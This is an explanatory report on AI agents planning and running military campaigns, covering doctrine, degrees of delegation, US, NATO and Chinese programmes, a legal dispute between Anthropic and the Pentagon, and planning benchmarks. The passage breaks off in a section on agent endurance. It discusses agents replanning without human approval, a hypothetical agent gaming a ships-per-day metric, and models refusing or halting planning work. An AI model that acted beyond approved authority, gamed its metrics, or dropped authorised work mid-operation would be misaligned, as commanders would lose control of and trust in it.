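# AI agents that plan and run military campaigns

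## What does it mean for an AI agent to plan and run a military campaign?

A military campaign is a series of related operations carried out over weeks or months to achieve one strategic objective. Today commanders and their staffs plan and run campaigns, using software for parts of the work. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by planning, acting through tools such as databases and messaging systems, and adjusting to the results. Delegating an entire campaign to such an agent would mean giving it the objective, letting it design the operations, and letting it issue or carry out orders for weeks while an enemy responds.

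### Tactics, campaigns and strategy

Armed forces commonly divide war into three levels. Tactics covers single battles, such as how a warship defends itself against a missile. Strategy covers a nation's aims and the resources its government will commit to them. The operational level lies between the two and is where commanders design campaigns. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's main planning manual, assigns this level the job of linking tactical activity to strategic objectives. A force can win its battles and still fail at this level if those victories do not achieve the government's aims.

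Within NATO, each level has its own headquarters. The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, gives political direction. A strategic headquarters turns that direction into tasks, joint force commands plan the campaign, and headquarters for each component of the force plan the tactical part. The tactical headquarters then submits its plan to the operational commander for approval, and the strategic headquarters reviews the operational plan, so several groups of people read a plan before anyone acts on it.

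In a fictional case, an enemy state has closed an international strait to merchant shipping, using mines and the threat of missiles from its shore. A coalition commander gives an AI agent the objective of reopening the strait and keeping it open for 30 days. "Open" means that at least 40 merchant ships pass safely each day. Traffic must start by day 10, so the campaign runs to day 40. The agent has a naval task group, a squadron of mine-clearing ships, aircraft at an ally's air base, and supply ships to support them. The commander sets four limits: no troops on enemy soil, no attacks on the enemy's capital, no attacks on civilian ships or ports, and no forces beyond those listed. A larger, nuclear-armed power backs the enemy and keeps a few warships nearby. The commander has written nothing about the enemy's military headquarters, or about what to do if an attack seems likely but has not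 yet come.

### How a staff makes the plan

US forces follow the Joint Planning Process, set out in the military publication JP 5-0, and NATO uses a similar sequence. When direction arrives from a higher headquarters, the staff begins with mission analysis, in which it works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models do this work, lists what the staff must produce: the tasks, the limits on action, the facts it can rely on, the assumptions it has to make, the information the commander still lacks, the risks to the mission and to the force, and a one-sentence restatement of the mission.

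In the strait campaign, the specified task is to reopen the waterway. An implied task, which no order states, is to protect the mine-clearing ships while they work. US planners call something the force must do a constraint (get traffic moving by day 10) and something it must not do a restraint (put troops ashore). A careful staff would also record its assumptions, such as that the ally will keep its air base open for 40 days.

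The ten fictional packets that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use imitate real staff papers. Each holds ten to twelve documents, from intelligence summaries to legal annexes, and the longest packet runs to 243,000 characters. As in real staff papers, some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. Errors made in reading them carry into every later step. Suppose an unconfirmed report places the last of the enemy's mines in the southern channel, and a staff officer records it as fact. Every option will then use the northern channel, and the people who compare the options will have no reason to reopen the question.

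The staff next develops courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission. One might quickly open a single narrow channel and escort ships through it. Another might first reduce the threat from the shore and open the full width of the strait later. In a wargame, officers play out each option against colleagues playing the enemy, to find where it fails or leads to unacceptable losses. The staff compares the results, the commander chooses an option, and the staff turns it into a detailed plan and orders.

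NATO treats planning as a continuous activity and holds that no planning process can accurately predict the results of a force's actions. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean proposal for automating much of the staff's work, describes the wider cycle as planning, preparation, execution and assessment, with phases that overlap when time is short. Plans also include branches, which are options for events the staff foresaw, and sequels, which are the operations that come next, depending on how the present one ends.

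### Commander's intent

Events will still depart from the plan, and subordinates may lose contact with headquarters. Commanders therefore add a statement of intent, a few sentences that give the operation's purpose and the end state they want. For the strait, the intent might be to restore normal merchant traffic, and sustain it, without a wider war. A captain who meets an unforeseen situation can then choose the action that best serves that purpose. This is the core of what Western armed forces call mission command, which NATO sums up as centralised intent and decentralised execution. It lets a force adapt faster than headquarters can write new orders.

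The method depends on much that the commander never writes down. Officers who share training, law and years of service have a fair idea of what their commander would not accept, and they fill the gaps in similar ways. Even if sinking the larger power's warships would make the strait safer, no captain needs a written rule to know that the commander does not want it. An AI agent would receive the same few sentences without the years of service. It might still fill the gaps well, because developers train language models on text that includes a great deal about war, law and what people mean by their orders, but a commander could not take that for granted.

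### How an AI agent would do the work

The agents discussed here run on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how such an agent works in military use. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and a description of the situation. It breaks the goal into subgoals, picks a step and acts through a tool, such as a database search, a simulation or an instruction to a sensor. It then assesses the result against the goal and repeats the cycle until the goal is met or the agent stops to ask a person. A memory of past steps carries information from one round to the next.

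One of Davidovic's examples is an agent directed to maintain air superiority over a sector. It might generate subgoals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder them as soon as a new radar track appears, without waiting for a person to do it. Davidovic is writing about battle management and merging sensor data, which are smaller jobs than a campaign, and she says it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice. An agent running the campaign in the strait would follow the same loop many thousands of times in 40 days, with subgoals for clearing mines, protecting ships, supply and intelligence. The full record would probably outgrow what a model can read at once, so by the later weeks the agent would be working largely from its own notes about the earlier ones.

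Many agents might also work on the same campaign. In *Beyond Linear Planning* (2025), Liikola and Blomvall, two military officers who favour the technology, expect groups of agents to split a large problem into smaller ones and work on them in parallel, together with human planners. They think this could free operational planning from fixed sequences and produce options that a staff bound by its institution's habits would miss.

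These agents are more general than older military software. They can work across many domains and invent their own means to an end, while a narrow system does only the job its designers built it for. Davidovic explains that programmers of older command systems had to anticipate the goals, such as alerting the operator when something crosses a perimeter or a battery runs low, so a commander could not set a new goal halfway through an operation. With a language model, the commander can say mid-operation that finding a hostage now matters most, and the agent will work out what to look for.

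In the strait, a narrow system might calculate efficient search routes for the mine-clearing ships, but it couldn't consider anything else. A general agent given the whole objective could notice that shipowners will stay away until insurers agree to cover the voyage, and make the insurers' confidence a subgoal. A good human planner would think of that too. This breadth makes general agents appealing to planners, but it also means that nobody can list in advance the methods such an agent might come up with.

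Generality is separate from competence, since a general agent may plan badly and a narrow program may outdo any human at its single task. A finished product also may not be clearly general or narrow. The design by Park and colleagues, for example, uses a language model to interpret operation plans alongside separate wargaming models for different levels of command.

### Week one and week three

A staff could write down beforehand most of the decisions that the strait agent faces in week one. They include which channel to clear first, how many warships should guard the mine-clearing squadron and how many should stay in reserve, and whether to start at once or spend two days learning more about where the mines are. These decisions are hard, but most of the information needed to make them exists on day one, and a commander can review the answers before anything moves.

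By week three, traffic is running and the campaign faces new problems. The mine-clearing crews are tired and their ships need repair. The enemy has given up on the channel and begun harassing merchant ships further out, where the plan provides no escorts. On day 17 the ally, under pressure at home, closes its air base to combat flights. The larger power announces that it will escort its own merchant ships through the strait, which puts its warships among the coalition's.

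A planner could have guessed at some of this, and a good plan would include a branch for losing the air base. But the form each problem takes depends on how the enemy responded to week one and on what the agent itself did then. If the agent used most of its defensive missiles to get the first ships through on time, it met the deadline but made day 25 much harder. A run of individual successes can bring a force to what planners call culmination, the point at which it can no longer keep up its current operation.

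The decisions in a military campaign depend on one another because they draw on the same ships, supplies and political goodwill. The agent also faces an opponent who is trying to make the plan fail. It may perform each task well and still handle the campaign badly, so an evaluator cannot judge it by scoring the tasks separately and adding up the marks. Feedback is slow, because a poor choice on day 3 may do no visible harm until day 20, when it is too late to choose differently.

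### Four degrees of delegation

How much any of this matters depends on what the commander has handed over. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

| Degree | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes documents such as a mission analysis or an order | Plan, decide and direct the force |
| Recommending | Develops and compares courses of action | Choose one, and direct the force |
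| Executing | Issues orders and tracks progress under a plan that the commander approved | Approve the plan and every change to it |
| Replanning | Changes the plan and acts on the new version without fresh approval | Set the objective and limits, watch, and step in if they see a reason |

The loss of the air base on day 17 shows how the roles differ. A drafting agent summarises what the loss means and leaves the rest to the staff. A recommending agent offers the commander several ways to protect the ships without those aircraft. An executing agent can switch to a branch that the commander approved beforehand, but must ask the commander if no branch fits. A replanning agent finds a new way to protect the ships and sends out the orders, and the commander reads about it afterwards.

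The system that Park and colleagues propose mainly recommends, since they present it as decision support for commanders and concentrate on the planning phase. Liikola and Blomvall count planning during execution as part of the agents' work, and they expect groups of agents to support adjustments in the middle of combat, "provided sufficient authorization". That condition matters because the line between carrying out a plan and making a new one is not always clear. Delaying a convoy by six hours is plainly execution, but taking warships from the mine-clearing squadron to cover for the missing aircraft could be either, and someone has to decide beforehand which it is. As fighting gets faster, it becomes more tempting to let the agent decide such cases itself.

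An agent that only drafts and recommends plans still poses risks. Davidovic argues that an agent that decides what data to collect and how to interpret it takes over judgments that people used to make, even if a person makes the final choice. A commander who picks among three options for the strait relies on the agent's account of where the mines are and on its judgment that these three options were the ones worth showing.

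Still, a person has to accept a bad idea in a draft or a recommendation before it can do harm. If the agent proposes striking the enemy's headquarters, which might well help keep the strait open, the commander can reject the proposal. The risks specific to long operations therefore increase mainly when an agent executes or replans. An executing agent may send hundreds of orders a day under a plan its commander approved once, and by week three a replanning agent may be following a plan that no person has approved.

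## What have armed forces built so far, and why do they want it?

There is no public evidence of an AI agent running a military campaign. Nearly all the systems that armed forces have disclosed are limited to drafting and recommending, the two lower degrees of delegation. The few that go further either handle narrow jobs or exist only in simulation. Much of this work is secret, so armed forces may have more advanced systems than the public record shows.

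### Planning software before language models

In 1991 the US military began using the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the movement of troops and cargo for the Gulf War. Planners had to match units with ships, aircraft and dates in enormous tables, where a single change could make the rest of the schedule unworkable. DART let them edit the schedule and run simulations to check whether there was enough transport. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later said that the savings had repaid three decades of the agency's spending on AI. DART helped draft only one part of the plan, and people still decided what to send and why.

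DARPA tried something more ambitious in the late 2000s with Deep Green. A commander would sketch a plan on a screen, and the software would fill in the details and simulate the ways the battle could go. Once fighting began, it would compare events with those simulations and warn the commander when the battle was heading toward a situation the staff had no plan for. Deep Green would have been a recommending system, but DARPA never fielded the complete version.

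Both programs could handle only what their engineers had described beforehand, whereas language models can work from the staff's documents. DARPA has since resumed work on machine-made strategies with a programme called SCEPTER.

### Thunderforge and Agent Network

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype for planning large operations. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that the prototype would combine language models from Scale and Microsoft with Lattice, a data-sharing system from the arms maker Anduril. Thunderforge's first users would be Indo-Pacific Command, which faces China, and European Command, which faces Russia. The innovation unit listed the uses as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment", according to Defense One's *Pentagon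 to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*.

Thunderforge would draft and recommend, which is more modest work than that list suggests. Its models would pull key details out of masses of reports and draft planning documents for officers to review, and the system would run wargames to compare courses of action. Scale promised that people would always oversee the tools.

Scale has larger ambitions for it. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on the company's blog, promises "living plans" that "self-heal as the battlefield changes". A plan that repaired itself without human approval would fall under replanning, the highest degree of delegation. But the post is vendor marketing, and its key passage describes what agents "will be designed to" do.

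Also in January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense. He ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. One of them, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Taken literally, the phrase covers everything from designing operations to firing weapons.

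Agent Network, which the Department of War launched on 25 June, is narrower. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and the smaller Lumbra supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The officials list battle management, decision support and targeting as its purposes, but not campaign planning. They also state that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that staff now coordinate by hand.

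According to this description, Agent Network only makes recommendations. The assurance about targets would not be enough to establish this, because an agent could reassign warships, reroute supplies or use up a reserve without selecting a target, and those decisions would shape the campaign in the strait more than most single strikes. But the officials also promise that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", which would cover such orders too.

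Hegseth's strategy also affects how long a planning agent would keep the same model. He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. The campaign in the strait lasts 40 days, so the model that planned it might be replaced before it ends.

### Systems that act on orders

Early in 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and its partners offered $100 million in prizes for "orchestrator" software. A commander would state in plain language what a group of uncrewed vehicles should achieve, along with the limits and the timing, and the software would turn this into coordinated movements. The vehicles would act on the software's instructions, so it would execute operations, but only at the tactical level. An agent running a campaign would need similar software to turn its decisions into movements.

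Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks and attacks those of enemies, is building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls an "agent workforce". He described it in October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The effort began in April with a few jobs, such as data engineering, and has grown to cover every role on a cyber protection team. Staff decide for each job which steps an agent may take alone. For now, a person stays involved in all of the work, and the human team checks the agents' output daily. Eubank expects to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable, moving them in small steps from drafting and recommending to execution.

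The newest US initiative is more about machines than planning. At the end of September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach its first working stage by October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. People could direct such a force in the usual way, but doing so without software becomes harder as the number of machines grows.

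### NATO and China

NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025 for the command that runs its operations. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage, and it now combines intelligence, satellite images and the positions of forces on one screen. NATO wants it for targeting, planning and faster decisions. NATO has published nothing that gives the software authority to issue orders, so it too belongs with the systems that draft and recommend.

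Chinese researchers have described the most complete delegation of command to AI, although only in simulation. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a college of the People's Liberation Army's National Defence University had built an "AI commander". It acted as the top commander in large computer wargames and made decisions without anyone's approval, which amounts to replanning. The researchers kept it in the laboratory, and it is unlikely to be given a real command because the Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces itself. A civilian team at Xi'an Technological University, also working on planning, claimed in 2025 that a system using the Chinese language model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds. Such claims are easy to make, and speed has little bearing on the quality of the assessments.

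### Language models in Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, on 3 January 2026. Six weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the operation through Palantir's software. Reuters relayed the claim but could not verify it (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Nobody had made public what Claude did, according to *AI in warfare* (The Indian Express, 2026).

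*AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) acknowledges, despite its headline, that Claude's part in the capture remains undisclosed. According to Martinez, a court ruling in September describes an Anthropic executive raising concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which the judges did not name. The court papers state that Claude processed classified documents, summarised threat assessments and translated intercepted material for the government. Anthropic has also acknowledged Claude's use in operational planning, which could mean anything from tidying a draft to proposing courses of action.

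More is known about the war with Iran, which began in February, because Transportation Command, which moves US troops and cargo around the world, has talked about its tools. In an interview for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, said the command had seated its data scientists in the operations centre for the first time, beside the people running the movements. Samuelson asked for a working version of each new tool within 24 hours, and the group produced about 33 apps in the first two weeks.

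One of the tools read incoming State Department cables and picked out those that mattered for transport, such as cables about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. In the strait, a tool like this might have caught the ally's doubts about its air base before day 17. Another tool summarised the previous day's movements for the commander, including how many ran late. Samuelson says it did in about 15 seconds what used to take four or five people hours. Both tools produce drafts, and the staff make the decisions about the movements.

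The public knows much less about the fighting itself. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that people made the final decisions. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a Turkish press report, says a senior Pentagon official claimed that the US had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in the strikes. Neither report makes clear whether a model proposed any part of the plan.

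### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had agreed to a wide range of military uses for Claude, including offensive cyber operations and weapons design, but it still prohibited the government from using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy called for models without such restrictions and for contracts that permit "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused to lift the restrictions, the government designated it a supply chain risk in late February and early March, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

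Either prohibition might not stop Claude from planning a campaign that people carried out. The dispute matters here because it is about who sets the limits on a military model and what happens if the model or its maker objects to an operation.

Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, and in August it won in California. Judge Rita Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that she found the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for its criticism and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

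Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges held that this law requires no malice on the company's part. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they gave weight to two earlier episodes. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and the company had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during a mission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more critical, noting that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government went on using its special version of Claude after the designation.

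As of late November, the designation still stood. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to hear it, because since 2018 it has reversed several panel rulings that had favoured the government.

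The military would have more reason to fear a refusal in a long campaign than in a single task. If an agent had directed the operation in the strait for three weeks and then refused an order, the staff would have to take over a plan they had not made, with ships already at sea. But an agent that could never refuse would also carry out a commander's worst order. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They used this argument against Anthropic, but it applies equally to OpenAI's models, and the department has been expanding its contracts with OpenAI.

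### The case for adoption

Much of the appeal is that software could spare staff officers tedious work. They spend hundreds of hours collecting data from incompatible computer systems before they can compare courses of action, according to Breaking Defense. They need the location of targets, the readiness of units, the capacity of ports and the stocks of spare parts. Software that gathers all this would give them more time to think. This is the best-supported argument for the software, because Transportation Command's tools did such work in a real war. But the figures come from the official in charge of the tools, and he gave no error rate for the summaries.

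Proponents also want tempo, the ability to decide and act faster than the enemy can respond. Tadross and Jonker say that American war plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They compare a force with AI agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. The comparison holds where planning slows the force down. When the strait agent loses the air base on day 17, a new plan within the hour could save ships. But an earlier plan doesn't make mine-clearing crews work faster, and commanders, unlike chess players, can't see everything the enemy has in play.

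A faster staff could also consider more options. Human planners usually have time to develop only a few courses of action. Tadross and Jonker want agents to run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions, and Liikola and Blomvall hope for ideas that a staff would exclude out of habit. An extra option is useful only if the simulation behind it represents the enemy realistically. If a thousand runs share the same mistaken assumption, their similar results don't show that the plan is sound.

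The Department of War also raised the prospect of greater precision and less risk to bystanders when it announced Agent Network. The record of older tools gives some reason to doubt this. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced it. That does not prove the software was to blame, and those tools were much more primitive than today's agents, but the promised benefits still need evidence.

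Fear that a rival will adopt the technology first underlies all of this. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and he concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what its users intend. Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, argues that hostile groups will use AI whatever rules the United States adopts, so its own forces must stay ahead. Some evidence supports him, as Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

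The fear is reasonable, but Chinese planners can reason the same way about the United States, and each side will then see the other's haste as evidence that its own fear is justified. The argument also rests on the assumption that the side with more automation will fight better, which depends partly on whether current models can plan well over weeks.

Many proponents want agents to support the staff, not run the campaign. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said in February 2025 that his headquarters already used a language model to help commanders make decisions, but that it was "not a replacement for human decisions", according to Defense One. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, developed this view in detail in *Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* (2025). They compared several ways of combining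 officers and AI agents in three scenarios of a Chinese attack on Taiwan: a blockade, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and a landing. They preferred their Adaptive Staff Model, in which agents revise plans continuously while officers question the results and feed corrections back. Because the scenarios were invented, the study cannot establish how a real headquarters would perform.

The model is also hard to reconcile with the argument for speed. Officers need time to question and correct a plan, and a commander who believes that the faster side wins will want to shorten that step. Under enough pressure, a staff could keep the feedback loop in its formal procedures but approve whatever the agents propose.

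## Can today's AI systems plan a campaign and sustain it for weeks?

Planning a campaign well and sustaining it are different abilities. A model might write a good plan for the strait on day one and lose track of it by day 20, or it might follow a poor plan steadily for weeks. Researchers have measured the two abilities separately, but no public test measures both over a period close to the length of a campaign.

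### How well models analyse a mission

The most detailed public evidence on planning quality comes from MA-Bench, a test of mission analysis that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026. They gave twenty language models the same ten fictional packets of staff papers and asked for a mission analysis of no more than 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no items for the ten cases. Most check for something a sound analysis must contain, and the rest check for a specific mistake. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, graded every answer against these items.

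The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Grok 4.6 scored 58%, Claude Opus 5 scored 56%, and the weakest model scored 38%. With only ten scenarios, the margins of error are wide, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

The models did worse when they had to work out more for themselves. The sixteen main models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that called for combining several facts, and 33% of those that they had to infer. In one scenario, US forces have orders to protect civilians in Cuba from their own government. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and, in another section, called for releasing evidence of the killings. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's control of the country, which was the idea behind the operation.

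The models also scored lower on requirements that involved looking ahead. They met 72% of the requirements on constraints and restraints, which the packets mostly spell out, but only 38% of those on decision points, when the commander will have to choose, and 31% of those on what the commander needs to find out before choosing. In the strait, a good staff would note on day one the date by which the coalition must know whether the ally will keep its air base open, and what the coalition will have to decide if the answer is no. A model could summarise the basing agreement perfectly and leave out both. A 40-day campaign depends heavily on anticipating such decisions.

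About six in ten of the missed requirements were omissions, and fewer than one in fifty involved a wrong or unsupported claim. These shares are rough, because the researchers sorted the failures by keyword and left 28% unclassified, but they suggest that a weak analysis usually contains no false statement for a reviewer to catch. The models averaged between three and five of the listed mistakes per analysis, and about half of those were critical. They made the listed mistake most often when listing known facts, 44% of the time. A typical mistake is treating an unconfirmed report as settled, the same error that would send every ship in the strait through the wrong channel.

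Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. Removing the 3,000-word limit helped more. Eighteen of the twenty models improved, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. So the test partly measures skill at choosing what to put in a short document. A busy commander needs that skill from a staff, but an agent running the campaign itself wouldn't have to keep its analysis that short.

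Nobody has given the test to people, so it is hard to know how bad 62% is. A planning team needs a week or more to write one such analysis, and the researchers spent their experts' time on the grading list instead. The four qualified planners who checked a sample of the grading agreed only moderately with one another. The grading model matched them about as well as they matched each other, except on the listed mistakes, where agreement was poor. The count of mistakes is therefore less trustworthy than the count of omissions. MA-Bench also covers only one step of planning, and the researchers have not yet shown that a higher score leads to a better plan.

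Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge and sells planning software to the US military. Modest scores do little to promote language models, but they could help sell a product that promises to make up for the models' weaknesses. The company has published the packets, the grading list and every graded answer, so outsiders can check the work.

A content filter cut off nine of the fifty analyses by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mid-sentence, without explanation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the incomplete analyses as written because they consider a refusal to plan for two crises in ten to be a fact about the system. This result is relevant to the court fight over Claude.

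### Generating courses of action

Once a military staff has defined the problem, it develops possible courses of action. In 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT, an early system for generating them. They gave a language model the mission and extracts from military doctrine, and it produced courses of action in seconds. A commander could then revise these in ordinary language. The researchers judged the plans by the outcomes of simulated battles.

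A simulator scores an agent only on what its designers chose to measure. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study and compares this reliance on numbers with the US body count in Vietnam. American officials treated enemy dead as a measure of progress, but units inflated their figures to please superiors, and the totals did not show whether the enemy was willing to go on fighting. A later survey found that only 2% of American commanders thought the measure was effective. An agent in the strait that optimised for 40 ships a day could similarly wear out the escorts to keep the number up.

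Newer generators divide the work among several agents. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhengzhou University in China, describes a system in which one agent proposes routes for a group of aircraft, a second estimates the likely success, losses and time for each route, and a third turns the best of them into a timed plan. A checker with fixed rules then sends the plan back for repair if it contains impossible actions. Finally, the plan runs in a simulator against an opponent, a small language model that the team trained to predict where the most valuable aircraft will go.

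Dividing the work among agents improved results against a simpler opponent. A single model writing the plan in one go succeeded in 72% of simulated runs, and the full team of agents succeeded in 86%. The 19.4% improvement reported in the study is this difference in relative terms. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. Against the opponent that predicts and reacts, the team's success rate dropped to 61%, but it still did better than the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded in 49% of runs.

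Huang and colleagues also asked a language model and human experts to rank seven plans before any simulation. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except for the order of the top two. The language model's ranking was further from the simulator's. One plan read well but suffered severe losses in the simulator, and the model had ranked it fourth. A planning agent without a good simulator to check its ideas would rely on that weaker kind of judgment.

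The study tested something much simpler than a campaign. The simulated battlefield has two dimensions, a run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and the planning side cannot change its plan once the run begins. The system proposes a course of action for one short engagement, and the study provides no evidence of how it would perform if losses carried over from one engagement to the next.

### Models beside human staffs

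In one experiment in autumn 2025, the US Air Force gave the same problems to software tools from several companies and officers from three countries. The problems included moving aircraft whose home base was damaged and protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, the officers took about 19 minutes to produce their courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of them viable. The best tool took under a minute, and 97% of its options were judged viable.

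Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the officers' normal training and put the officers under time pressure. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the data beforehand, including every spreadsheet. Producing options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for real operations. The 97% figure is for the best tool, and the official account gives no figures for the others.

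Even so, trained officers facing unfamiliar problems under pressure produced workable options less than half the time, which is a reason not to read too much into MA-Bench. MA-Bench has no human score, so nobody can say whether 62% would be a poor score for a real staff.

Results from an earlier round were more mixed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than the human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". A planner that is as accurate as a human but produces thousands of options also gives the staff far more bad options to weed out.

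Armies have also tried language models at higher levels. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which a team planning for the Pacific used Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. In a separate exercise about a Chinese cyberattack, the students forgot to consider Taiwan, and the model never mentioned it.

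The two authors conclude from this that language models cannot, by design, draw the kind of inference that war demands, because they only recombine patterns in their training data. That goes beyond their evidence, which they call anecdotal and which comes from a model now two generations out of date. The models in MA-Bench met a third of the requirements that no document stated, so they do make such inferences, though too rarely. The failure over resources looks more persistent, since analysis of forces and resources was still among the weaker steps in MA-Bench, where the models met 41% of the requirements.

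Other trials had mixed results. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI helped novice planners work faster and apply doctrine better in a wargame at the Army's staff college. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's software to plan for a battalion. The software produced some effective plans, but it also misread data and gave inconsistent answers. Inconsistency matters more in a long operation, because an agent that replans every day could reverse its plan even if nothing had changed.

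The closest example to campaign planning comes from US Forces Japan, where officers used Claude and other models in their everyday work on a peacetime campaign plan. Denzel, one of the planners, describes this work in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026). The models quickly produced tidy descriptions of the headquarters' purpose, but each description favoured one of its roles and distorted the others. Because new versions took almost no effort to produce, the planners could compare them and see where each one failed. They eventually advised the commander to accept that the headquarters had three separate roles.

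Denzel found that the models organised problems well but could not decide what should come first when goals conflict. He argues that better data would not fix this, because priorities express a commander's choice, which the data cannot contain. The commander can tell the agent what matters most, and that works on day one in the strait. But those few sentences of intent may not settle how the agent should weigh merchant traffic against the safety of its own ships on day 17, when the air base is gone.

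### How long an agent can keep working

The standard measure of AI agents' endurance comes from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which fail more often on the longer ones. It fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's 50% time horizon. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner.

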